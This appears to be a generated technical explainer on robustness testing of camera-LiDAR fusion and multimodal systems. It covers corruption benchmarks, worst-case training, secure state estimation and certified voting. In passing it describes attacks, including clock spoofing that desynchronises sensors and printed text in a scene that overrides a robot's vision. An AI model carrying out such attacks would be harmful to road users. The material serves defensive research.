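# Stress-testing systems that fuse several sources: noise, adversarial perturbation and contradictory inputs

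## What is a fusion pipeline, and what does it mean to perturb one?

Sensor fusion, often called multimodal fusion when the inputs include text, combines several streams of data into one estimate. Self-driving cars fuse camera images with data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects. Some speech recognisers fuse sound with video of the speaker's lips, and some question-answering systems fuse an image with documents from a search. Engineers fuse streams partly because one carries information another lacks, and partly in the hope that good inputs will make up for a bad one. A stress test checks whether good inputs do this by damaging an input on purpose and measuring how much worse the output gets.

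A source is one input stream to a fusion system. A modality is the kind of signal a source carries (image, sound, text, point cloud), so a car with six cameras has six sources in one modality. The fusion pipeline is the whole chain of steps that aligns the sources, combines them and produces one output. A perturbation is any deliberate change to an input made for a test.

### One pedestrian, two sensors

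Suppose a car has to locate a pedestrian 30 metres ahead with one camera and one LiDAR. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, describes cameras as good at edges, colour and position within the image but poor at depth. LiDAR is accurate in three dimensions, but its points are sparse and give less information about what an object is.

The pipeline first has to match camera images and LiDAR scans in time. A camera exposure is almost instantaneous, while a rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second per turn, according to *Driving Datasets Literature Review* (2019), and the car keeps moving during the scan. Caesar and colleagues triggered each camera as the LiDAR swept across the centre of that camera's view. Their cameras ran at 12 frames a second and the LiDAR at 20, so some scans still had no matching image.

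Cars on the road usually pair messages by timestamp. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, write the common rule out formally. For an image with timestamp $t_C$, the software picks the LiDAR scan whose timestamp $t_L$ lies nearest, and accepts the pair if

$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau .$$

In the test network, the tolerance $\tau$ was 0.10 seconds. The rule uses only the timestamps, not the content of the image or the scan.

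Alignment in space relies on calibration, the stored position and orientation of each sensor. The software uses it to project a LiDAR point into the image and find the matching pixel. A one-degree error in orientation shifts a point 30 metres away by about half a metre, roughly the width of a pedestrian.

Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each source into features, lists of numbers that summarise what matters for the task. A fusion module combines the features, and a final network outputs a three-dimensional box with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a velocity. On nuScenes, the box counts as a match if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues preferred this to the usual measure of overlap because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift brings the overlap to zero. Mean average precision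 (mAP) summarises the results. It rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it produces more false alarms.

### Early, mid and late fusion

The pipeline above uses mid fusion, which combines learned features. An early-fusion version would combine raw or nearly raw data, for instance by giving each LiDAR point a label from the image ("person", "road") and running a LiDAR detector on the labelled points. In late fusion, each source has its own complete detector, and the pipeline merges their predictions. *CLOCs* (2020) does this with 2D boxes from a camera detector and 3D boxes from a LiDAR detector. It projects the 3D boxes into the image, where two correct detections of the same pedestrian should overlap, so late fusion still depends on calibration.

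Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts the merging of features as early fusion. *MultiCorrupt*, a benchmark of damaged camera and LiDAR data by Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists the detector Frustum PointNet under early fusion, while *DecoratingFusion* (2025) lists it under late fusion. *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception* (2022) drops the three classes because several newer methods fit none of them well.

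*DecoratingFusion* describes late fusion as highly reliable, since each detector can work without the others, but says that the combination is coarse and accuracy is often poor. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that early fusion is susceptible to corrupted data and that fusing deeper features can be more robust. This is plausible, but all five detectors in their benchmark fuse at the feature level, so their measurements cannot settle the comparison.

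### Which information can replace which

How well the LiDAR can replace a broken camera depends on how much the information from the two sensors overlaps. Both give the pedestrian's direction, so that information is redundant. They are complementary for distance, which comes mostly from the LiDAR, and appearance, which comes mostly from the camera. A car that loses its LiDAR may still detect a person ahead and to the left, but with only a rough estimate of the distance.

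Information theory makes this exact. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the sources and $Y$ the correct answer. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the sources reveal about the answer. It splits into four parts, in a decomposition that *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) restates:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S .$$

Redundancy $R$ is available from either source, uniqueness $U_1$ or $U_2$ from one of them only, and synergy $S$ only from both together. Source 2 alone provides $R + U_2$. If source 1 fails, the system therefore loses $U_1 + S$, and $R$ is the only part of source 1's contribution that survives. (Terms vary here too: *ICYM2I* (2025) uses "complementary" for synergy alone, whereas the everyday sense covers uniqueness as well.)

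In a toy example, suppose each source is a random bit. If the answer is 1 only when both bits are 1, then $R$ is 0.31 bits and $S$ is 0.5, so losing one source leaves 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. If the answer is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 (XOR), all the information is synergy, and the remaining source alone provides no information about the answer. Real tasks contain synergy too. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated a high share of it in sarcasm detection, where the clue is often a clash between the words and the way the speaker says them.

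Liang and colleagues also removed sources from trained models. The drop in performance had a correlation of 0.8 with the uniqueness of the missing source. Among cases with almost no uniqueness, the correlation was 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy, much as the formula predicts. But the formula describes an ideal predictor that detects when a source is missing. A trained network may have learned to take the shared information only from the camera, in which case the redundant copy in the LiDAR doesn't help when the camera is removed.

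*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) proposes increasing redundancy through training that rewards the information each source carries on its own, but notes that this cannot help in a task like XOR. It also found no surveyed method that tries to avoid synergy, although doing so would suit a car whose sensors occasionally drop out.

### The test as a comparison

Write the whole pipeline as a function of its $k$ sources,

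$$y = f(x_1, \dots, x_k),$$

and let $T_s$ be an operator that changes an input with severity $s$. To test source 1, one runs $f(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ and $f(T_s(x_1), x_2, \dots, x_k)$ on the same scenes and scores both outputs against the same correct answers. The result is a difference or a ratio, and repeating the test for several values of $s$ gives a curve. An operator may also act on several sources at once, or on the data that links them.

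Four kinds of change go under the name of perturbation.

| Kind of change | On the example | How the tester chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Grain in a dark image; LiDAR points missing at random | Random draws from a fixed recipe |
| Loss of a source | No image arrives | Removal of the source, for one frame or for good |
| Contradiction between sources | A current image paired with an old scan, each normal in itself | A pairing of valid inputs that describe different things |
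| Optimised attack | A printed pattern that makes the detector miss the pedestrian | A search for the most harmful change within a limit |

Noise and attack differ in their mathematics even where the size of the change is the same. If $L$ is the error and $\delta$ the change to source 1, a noise test estimates an average and an attack seeks a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, L\big(f(x_1+\delta, x_2)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f(x_1+\delta, x_2)\big),$$

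provided the noise stays inside the attacker's limit $B$. The right-hand side can be far larger, so good results under noise are weak evidence about attacks. Loss and contradiction differ in another way. A missing image leaves a gap that simple software can detect, whereas an old scan under a fresh timestamp passes every check that looks at one source at a time.

### Where the change enters

A tester can introduce the same fault at several points in the pipeline, and each point tests a different set of components. A change to the raw signal, such as fog in the image, passes through the encoder, fusion and output. If the tester adds the fog to a stored file, the test doesn't cover the lens or the camera's automatic exposure.

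Shahriar and colleagues changed the timing of camera images and LiDAR scans but not their contents. They tested MVXNet, a detector that fuses the two, on recordings with about ten scans a second. Delaying the LiDAR stream by one frame cut pedestrian mAP from 87.6 to 34.2 and car mAP from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera stream had little effect. Most of the damage probably comes from outdated positions rather than disagreement between the sources, because a given LiDAR delay produced nearly the same result whether or not the camera was late too. A car at 36 km/h moves a metre in a tenth of a second, so a detector that takes its positions from the old scan puts its boxes where objects used to be. A system that tracks objects over time was instead more sensitive to camera delay, and a delay of three frames cut its tracking accuracy for cars by 73%.

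Perturbations can also realistically enter through calibration, because heat, vibration and stress on the mountings shift sensors in use. *MambaFusion* (2026) rotates the stored camera pose by growing angles and leaves the LiDAR fixed. At half a degree, which it gives as a realistic drift, its detector kept 98.1% of its clean performance, and 96.7% without the module that corrects alignment. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares two faults that produce the same misalignment between camera and LiDAR, one with the LiDAR wrongly calibrated to the vehicle and one with the camera wrongly calibrated. Detection suffered mainly in the LiDAR case and very little in the camera case, probably because most detectors use the LiDAR as their reference, so a rotated LiDAR rotates every box with it. A test like *MambaFusion*'s, which rotates only the camera pose, therefore covers only the milder of the two faults.

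A tester can also alter the features directly, after the encoders produce them. This isolates the fusion module, which helps find the cause of a failure. But the altered features may not match any image or scan that a sensor could produce, so a failure in this test may not correspond to any failure on the road.

Text gives the tester another place to perturb the pipeline. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists several driving datasets that pair camera and LiDAR recordings with written questions and answers. Suppose the car also retrieves notices about roadworks, and one of them falsely declares the crossing closed to pedestrians. If the tester plants the notice in the document store, it can do harm only if the search step finds it, so the test covers retrieval and fusion together. If the tester pastes it straight into the model's input, the test covers only how the model handles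 a false document once it has been retrieved. The second version will usually show more failures, and it overstates the risk if the search would rarely have returned that notice. Text can also arrive through the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an attack in which printed words in a scene override a robot's visual recognition and affect its actions.

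### Who makes the change

A threat model specifies who changes what, with what knowledge, and within which budget. The budget may limit the size of a change, the number of frames or the number of sources. Li and colleagues use the standard division of attacker knowledge, in which a white-box attacker has full access to the model and a black-box attacker has none. They also separate digital attacks, which edit the data, from physical attacks, which place something in front of the sensors. This distinction affects the budget because one roadside object can alter the camera image and the LiDAR scan at once.

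Shahriar and colleagues consider an attacker who gets into the car's internal network through the diagnostic port, a remote exploit or the supply chain. This attacker can tamper with timing but not with images, scans or the model. A stealthy attacker also keeps the reported timestamps within the pairing tolerance, but this restricts only the reported gap between image and scan, so a scan half a second old passes if its timestamp is fresh. To show that the access is practical, they built a bench network of four small computers. One advertised a superior clock, so the standard synchronisation protocol made that clock the reference for the others. When the researchers set it back in steps of 0.2 seconds, the fusion computer began to pair data from different moments.

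A test of faults without an attacker should similarly state which parts fail, how often, and whether they fail together. A loose mounting shifts a camera's angle independently of the model's weaknesses, so average performance over plausible angles is a fair measure of the fault's effect. If an attacker can choose the angle, the relevant figure is performance in the worst case.

### What a robustness score establishes

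Beemelmanns and colleagues divide a detector's performance on damaged data by its performance on clean data and call the ratio resistance ability. By this measure, MVXNet keeps 0.39 of its pedestrian mAP when the LiDAR is delayed by one frame. Their overall score averages the ratio over ten types of damage at three severities, all weighted equally, using scenes from one dataset. Fog therefore counts as much as a lost camera, however often either occurs on the road, so the score doesn't estimate how often a car would fail.

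It also does not cover an eleventh type. Adding more changes to a test can only lower the worst performance or leave it the same. One bad result therefore proves that a weakness exists, however many changes are added later, but no number of good results can rule out a weakness to an untried change without a mathematical guarantee. Li and colleagues describe MMCert, a method that derives provable bounds for models with several modalities. Such a bound covers every change within its stated budget, including those that nobody has tested.

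## How many bad sources can the good ones outvote?

The harm that one bad source does depends on the rule that combines it with the others. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The most accurate weighted average weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/1 + x_2/4}{1/1 + 1/4} = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 .$$

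The variance of this estimate is 0.8, lower than that of either sensor alone. But if the better sensor develops a constant error $b$, the estimate shifts by $0.8b$. Equal weights would reduce that shift to $0.5b$ but raise the variance to 1.25 when both sensors work. The weights that minimize variance when both sensors work therefore make the estimate more sensitive to a fault in the more accurate one.

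A third sensor makes voting possible. If the readings are 10.1, 9.9 and 25, the mean is 15 and the median is 10.1. The median would still be 10.1 if the bad reading were a million, because only the order of the readings matters. Two bad readings can shift the median, though. With 10.1, 25 and 25, it is 25. If the two bad sensors err in opposite directions, say at −5 and 25, the median is 10.1 again. Unrelated faults may cancel out this way, but a shared fault or an attacker can push both readings to the same side. The median is certain to stay within the range of the good readings only while fewer than half of all readings are bad.

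This kind of voting doesn't work with one camera and one LiDAR, because a disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. The two also measure partly different things, and their weights come from training a network, not from known error variances.

### What training on clean data leaves undecided

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, worked out what happens to the weights in a simple case, where the correct answer is a weighted sum of three components:

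$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3 .$$

Only source 1 contains $z_1$ (colour in a camera image, for instance), and only source 2 contains $z_2$ (depth in a LiDAR scan). Both contain $z_3$, which might indicate whether an object is present at all. A linear model that receives both sources sees $z_3$ twice and gives it two weights, $g_1$ for the copy in source 1 and $g_2$ for the copy in source 2:

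$$f(x_1,x_2) = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + (g_1 + g_2)^T z_3 .$$

On clean data the model is exact whenever $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$. Clean training therefore fixes the sum of the two weights but not the split between them, and the split determines what happens when one source fails. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ enters every component of source $i$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\lVert\beta_i\rVert^2 + \lVert g_i\rVert^2\right).$$

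For example, let the three true weights be 1, 2 and 3, and let $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Split of the shared weight | Clean error | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1 = 0$, $g_2 = 3$ | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| $g_1 = 1.5$, $g_2 = 1.5$ | 0 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| $g_1 = 2$, $g_2 = 1$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A test on clean data can't distinguish these models, although one of them has an error of 13 when source 2 is noisy. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution divides the shared weight evenly. But a lopsided split gives the same clean error, and a deep network has many more ways to reach that error.

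Their remedy is to train on the worst single-source failure. The loss they propose, MAXSSN (maximum single source noise), adds noise $\epsilon_i$ to one source at a time and keeps the largest of the resulting errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAXSSN}} = \max_i \, \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\epsilon_i,\dots,x_k)\big).$$

If the model must also stay exact on clean data, the best split in the linear case is

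$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2 - \lVert\beta_1\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta_3\rVert^2}\right)\beta_3 ,$$

with the rest going to $g_2$. The source whose own information matters less takes more of the shared weight, until noise in either source does equal harm. In the example this gives the split of 2 and 1.

The formula applies only while neither source dominates. If $\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2$ is at least $\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\beta_3\rVert^2$, all the shared weight goes to source 1, and noise in source 2 still causes an error of $\sigma^2\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2$. No split of the shared weight can reduce that error, because source 1 contains no copy of $z_2$.

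Adding noise to all sources at once, the more obvious way to train for robustness, selects a different model, the even split. This model has the lowest error in the last column of the table, but its worst single-source error is 6.25 instead of 5.

An optimised attack that can shift every component by up to a fixed amount does damage in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the weights on the shared component sum to 3 for every split between 0 and 3, so an attack on both sources does the same damage to all three models in the table. Kim and Ghosh conclude that, in balanced cases like this one, training against attacks on both sources can also protect against an attack on one. That protection is possible but not guaranteed, because the lopsided and balanced splits do equally well under such training.

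Kim and Ghosh then tried the idea on AVOD, a neural network that detects cars in three dimensions from camera images and LiDAR data. In every second training step, their algorithm makes one noisy copy of the input per source, computes the error on each copy and updates the network on the copy with the largest error. The other steps use clean data. They tested on KITTI, a driving dataset, and reported the lower of two scores, one with noisy images and one with noisy LiDAR data. The figures below are average precision in per cent.

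| Training data | Easy cars, clean | Easy cars, worse source noisy | Moderate cars, clean | Moderate cars, worse source noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Clean, and noise in both sources | 76.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Clean, and the worst single-source noise | 76.3 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

The gain under noise is large. On clean data, the network maintained its performance on easy cars but lost 5.6 points on moderately difficult ones, although the abstract claims that clean performance is preserved. Each network was trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on, so the scores don't show how it would handle a different fault. Which source counts as "worse" also depends on the chosen noise levels. The pixel noise had a standard deviation of 191 on a scale of 0 to 255, the LiDAR noise had one of 15 centimetres, and there is no natural way to compare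 their severity.

The linear theory only partly predicts the network's behavior. It predicts that training on noise in both sources works best when both are noisy, but single-source training scored higher in that case too (69.3 against 61.3 for easy cars). The fusion module's design also mattered. AVOD averages the features from the two sources. When Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which features to mix, the score for easy cars under noise rose from 47.4 to 62.0 without any training on noise. With that layer, training on noise in both sources scored higher than single-source training for easy cars (74.2 against 68.2) but lower for moderate ones (58.3 against 60.4).

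### Two states that fit the same readings

Control theory gives an exact limit for sensors that can return any value. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) considers an attacker who controls up to $k$ sensors, knows the system's equations and has unlimited computing power. The set of corrupted sensors doesn't change over time, but the defender doesn't know which they are.

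A system is observable if its readings, collected over time, determine its state. Without noise, the state can be estimated exactly despite this attacker if and only if the system stays observable after any $2k$ sensors are removed. Earlier papers had proved this, and Mishra and colleagues rederived it from the theory of error-correcting codes.

A stationary object is at an unknown point $(a,b)$, and five sensors each measure a different combination of $a$ and $b$. Any two readings determine the point, so the system stays observable if any three sensors are removed, but not if four are. The condition therefore holds for one corrupted sensor and fails for two. Suppose the object is at $(3,1)$ and an attacker controls sensors 4 and 5.

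| Sensor | Quantity measured | Correct reading at (3,1) | Correct reading at (3,2) | Reading received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | $a+b$ | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | $a-b$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | $a+2b$ | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The readings fit an object at $(3,1)$ with sensors 4 and 5 corrupted. They fit an object at $(3,2)$ with sensors 2 and 3 corrupted just as well. Both explanations involve two corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can determine which is correct. Waiting doesn't help because the object doesn't move.

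The ambiguity disappears if only one sensor is corrupted. Any two correct readings determine the point, so two different points can share at most one. Any wrong point therefore disagrees with at least four of the true readings. After an attacker changes one reading, a wrong point still disagrees with at least three, while the true point disagrees with only one.

If every sensor measures the whole state, the condition reduces to an ordinary majority, with at least $2k+1$ sensors for $k$ corrupted ones. If it takes any $m$ sensors to determine the state, the requirement rises to $2k+m$. For a point on a plane, where $m=2$, that means four sensors to tolerate one corrupted sensor and six to tolerate two. Only sensors that provide information about the quantity in question count toward the total. On a car with six cameras, most point away from any given pedestrian and don't count toward estimating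 that pedestrian's position.

Detecting an attack takes fewer good sensors than correcting for it. In the example, the correct readings for any two points differ on at least four sensors, so an attacker who controls three can't turn one valid set of readings into another. The received readings in the table fit no single point, which shows that something is wrong but not which sensors are corrupted. A system could still use that information to decline to answer.

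Noise makes both tasks harder because it makes even good sensors disagree slightly. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), a shorter version of the work, illustrates the solution with three sensors, one of which may be corrupted. The method runs a Kalman filter, a standard way to update an estimate as new readings arrive, on each pair of sensors. It compares each pair's readings with that pair's estimate over a long period, and accepts the pair if the differences are no larger than noise would explain.

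The accepted group may still include a corrupted sensor, but the proof shows that over a long enough period the average error will be almost as low as that of the least accurate group of $p-k$ honest sensors, where $p$ is the total. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker can set the corrupted sensors' readings to zero, removing all their information. The bound applies only to the average, so the error can still be large for a short time. The number of groups also grows quickly, from five when one sensor in five is corrupted to 15,504 when five in twenty are. In the longer paper, Mishra and colleagues use a logic-based search to avoid checking every group.

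### A weaker condition for a weaker attacker

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims that this condition is too strict. If $s$ sensors are corrupted, the system would only have to stay observable after the removal of any $s$ sensors, not $2s$. The five sensors above would then tolerate three corrupted ones instead of one, even though the good sensors would be in the minority.

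The theorem behind the claim guarantees only that the true state is somewhere in a list of candidates. Liu's procedure leaves out each possible set of $s$ corrupted sensors in turn and computes the state from the remaining readings. One of these sets is the corrupted one, so one of the results must be the true state. Liu acknowledges that this alone doesn't reveal which. To find it, one of Liu's methods looks for a value that occurs repeatedly in the list. This method requires the system to stay observable when any $s+1$ sensors are removed.

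The five-sensor example shows when this works. With two corrupted sensors, the method computes a point from each of the ten possible pairs. Sensors 1, 2 and 3 are good, and all three pairs among them give $(3,1)$. If sensors 4 and 5 return arbitrary values such as 40 and −13, the other seven pairs give seven different points, so only the true point repeats. But with the readings in the table, sensors 1, 4 and 5 all fit $(3,2)$, so that point also occurs three times.

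Liu's other method checks whether each candidate state follows the system's equations from one moment to the next. It doesn't break the tie either, because an object at rest at $(3,2)$ also satisfies the equations.

The two results therefore assume different attackers. Liu explains that an attacker can prevent reconstruction by making the false readings consistent with each other. To do this, the attacker must know the exact matrices used in the reconstruction and control the right sensors at the right times, and the necessary equations must have a solution. Liu calls this very hard, while Mishra and colleagues assume an attacker with the necessary knowledge and computing power. In Liu's main numerical example, four of six sensors carry large false signals, including a sine wave with an amplitude of 1,500 and an offset of just over 2,000. Both methods recover the state, but the false signals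 aren't consistent with any single false state, so the example doesn't test the attack that Liu calls very hard.

Liu also argues that the earlier condition is too strict because the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed. Mishra and colleagues also assume a fixed set. The factor of two arises because two different fixed sets can explain the same readings. In the table, the corrupted sensors could be 4 and 5 or 2 and 3.

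Liu's condition for certain recovery is that the true state makes up more than half of the list. With one of five sensors corrupted, the true state accounts for six of the ten pairs, and with two corrupted, it accounts for three. The guarantee therefore covers only one corrupted sensor, as before. Liu's methods may still be useful for independent faults, because broken sensors will rarely agree on a wrong state by chance. They help much less against a common cause, such as a faulty clock that makes several sensors wrong in a consistent way.

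Control theorists are still working on the problem. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for estimating attacks on a few sensors, focusing on attacks that stay constant over time, like the one in the table.

### Votes over random samples

The results from control theory need equations that link each reading to the state. A neural network that recognises emotions from video and sound has no such equations. MMCert, the method with provable bounds mentioned earlier, obtains its votes in another way. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, treat each modality as a collection of elements, such as pixels, video frames or individual audio values, and proceed as follows:

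1. Draw $k_i$ elements at random from the $n_i$ elements of each modality $i$, and discard the rest.
2. Run the model on this small sample.
3. Repeat many times, and output the most frequent answer.

The attacker may change up to $r_i$ elements of modality $i$ in any way, so each modality has its own budget. A changed element can affect only the samples that contain it. The probability that a sample contains none of them is

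$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

An attack can therefore reduce the probability of the leading answer by at most $1-q$, and raise that of the runner-up by at most $1-q$. Apart from small rounding terms, the output can't change if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-q),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the original probability of the leading answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Both bounds come from the counted votes, so the guarantee has a stated confidence, 99.9% in the experiments.

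The first experiment used RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors speak with different emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio values. MMCert took 100 votes, each based on a random sample of 5 frames and 1,000 audio values. With up to eight changes allowed in each modality, it guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips. Randomised ablation, an older method that samples from a single pool of frames and audio values, guaranteed none.

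For eight changes in each modality, $q$ is about 0.61, so the formula requires the leading answer to be ahead by 0.78. For ten, the required lead is 0.93. A unanimous result from 100 votes supports a lower bound of about 0.92 at the chosen confidence, so MMCert could not have certified any clip at ten changes. Its reported score of zero there reflects the number of votes and doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. A unanimous result from 1,000 votes would support a bound of 0.99, which is enough. The zero for randomised ablation at eight changes probably has the same cause, since its pooled sampling lowers $q$ to about 0.54.

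The second experiment was road segmentation, in which a network uses a colour camera image and a depth image of the same size to mark the pixels that show free road. Wang and colleagues trained on 231 scenes from KITTI and tested on 58. MMCert drew 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per sample, voted on each pixel separately and abstained where the vote was too close to certify. It gave better guarantees than randomised ablation for every combination of budgets they tried. They also found that drawing fewer pixels from the depth image helps if an attacker can change more pixels there than in the colour image.

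These guarantees apply to the voting system, not to the network inside it. The network has to run 100 times per input. It also has to be trained on inputs with at least 95% of the elements missing, because networks trained the usual way do badly on them.

The budget also limits how many elements can change, but not how much each one changes. It covers an attacker who replaces eight video frames completely, but not one who adds faint noise to every frame. It doesn't cover fog or a delayed stream either, since they alter nearly every element. For sound, the budget is tiny, because eight audio values last about a third of a millisecond.

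The guarantee also cannot cover the loss of a whole source. Even if the sound is intact and every possible sample gives the same answer, the condition fails once an attacker changes more than 13 of the 108 video frames. Drawing a single frame per sample would raise the limit to just under half of the frames, the same as for a median.

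## How are rule-generated perturbations built, and what do they reveal?

Fog, a loose sensor mounting or a dead camera changes far more of an input than MMCert's budgets allow. For faults like these, researchers measure the effect on performance instead of proving a bound on it. They alter recorded data by fixed rules that don't depend on the system under test, so every system faces the same changes. Researchers usually call these changes corruptions.

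### The recipes in MultiCorrupt

Beemelmanns and colleagues built MultiCorrupt by altering the stored images and LiDAR scans of nuScenes. The table lists the settings.

| Corruption | Sensor | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Camera | Brightness added | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Darkness | Camera | Low-light noise (a lower value is worse) | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Missing camera | Camera | Chance of losing an image | 20% | 40% | 60% |
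| Fewer points | LiDAR | Points removed at random | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Fewer beams | LiDAR | Beams left out of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Fog | Both | Visibility | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow | Both | Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |
| Motion blur | Both | Spread of the added jitter | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | Rotation, and share of data affected | 1°, 20% | 2°, 40% | 3°, 60% |
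| Temporal misalignment | Both | Chance of a frozen frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |

For the two misalignments, higher severity levels also affect more frames. At level 1, four in five frames are undamaged, so a detector that failed on every affected frame would still keep roughly 80% of its score. Averaged over the three levels, the fault affects 40% of frames. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that the loss grows linearly with the share of frozen frames. One of the five detectors in MultiCorrupt loses 26% on average under temporal misalignment. If the linear relationship also holds there, that detector loses about 65% on the frozen frames. These frames are frozen at random, whereas an attacker could choose when to freeze them.

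The form of the damage matters more than the amount. Randomly removing 70 to 90% of the LiDAR points lowered the five detectors' scores by 12% on average. Removing whole beams lowered them by 31%, even though it removes fewer points, between half and seven-eighths. Random removal thins out every object evenly, while missing beams leave horizontal gaps that can probably hide a distant pedestrian.

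The effect of a calibration error also depends on its direction. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, rotated the LiDAR calibration by one degree around each of three axes and tested three detectors on KITTI. The detectors kept about 80% of their score when the rotation was around either of two axes, but between 4 and 9% when it was around the third. A benchmark that reports only the size of the angle averages these results together.

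### One fog for two sensors

Simulated fog should match between a camera image and a LiDAR scan of the same scene. Beemelmanns and colleagues start from an existing simulator that adds fog to LiDAR scans and translate its parameters into settings for a second simulator that adds fog to images, so that both use the same visibility in metres.

The standard optics of fog shows what this implies. Light that travels a distance $d$ keeps the fraction

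$$t(d) = e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{3}{V},$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Light from a pedestrian 30 metres away crosses the fog once on its way to the camera. A laser pulse crosses it twice, so it keeps only $t(d)^2$. At a visibility of 300 metres, the camera receives 74% of the light and the LiDAR 55%. At 150 metres the figures are 55% and 30%, and at 50 metres they are 17% and 3%. Droplets also reflect some of the laser light back, which can produce false points.

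If a tester chose the two fog settings separately, the image might show light mist while the scan showed dense fog. The test would then measure how the system responds to a contradiction between sources that no weather produces. Gao and colleagues avoided this in the same way, by using one rainfall rate or one visibility for both sensors.

### A ratio that can reverse a ranking

MultiCorrupt's resistance ability is the ratio of a detector's nuScenes detection score (NDS) on corrupted data to its NDS on clean data. Half of the NDS is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes of the objects it finds.

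Resistance ability is a ratio, so it measures the share of its performance a system keeps under corruption rather than how well it performs. Suppose corruption lowers one detector's score from 70 to 49 and another's from 50 to 45. Their resistance abilities are 0.70 and 0.90, so the second ranks higher, but the first still performs better under the corruption and is the better choice for a buyer who expects fog.

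This happens in MultiCorrupt's own results, though by a small margin. Under motion blur, the detector BEVFusion keeps 0.866 of its clean score and the detector SparseFusion keeps 0.848, but SparseFusion starts from a higher clean score and still ends up 0.28% ahead. Beemelmanns and colleagues also report a second measure, which divides a detector's scores under a corruption by BEVFusion's scores under the same corruption, so that a good clean score no longer counts against a detector.

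The ratio also depends on which score is used to compute it. When Yu and colleagues limited the LiDAR to a forward view of 120 degrees, the detector TransFusion kept 30% of its mAP but 65% of its NDS. Half of the NDS is computed only from the objects the detector finds, so that half can stay high even when the detector misses most objects.

### Five detectors and five explanations

The table gives the clean NDS of the five detectors and the share of that score each one keeps under corruption, averaged over the three severities. The last column is the average over all ten corruptions.

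| Detector | Clean NDS | Fewer beams | Fog | Spatial misalignment | Missing camera | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.974 | 0.865 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 0.689 | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.954 | 0.834 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 0.676 | 0.752 | 0.705 | 0.974 | 0.830 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.685 | 0.985 | 0.824 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 0.655 | 0.583 | 0.731 | 0.842 | 0.795 |

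The five detectors depend much more on the LiDAR than on the cameras. On average, they keep at least 94% of their score under each of the three camera-only corruptions, but at most 89% under each of the seven that affect the LiDAR.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences to the detectors' designs. They didn't change one design feature at a time and retest, so their explanations are conjectures, some better supported than others.

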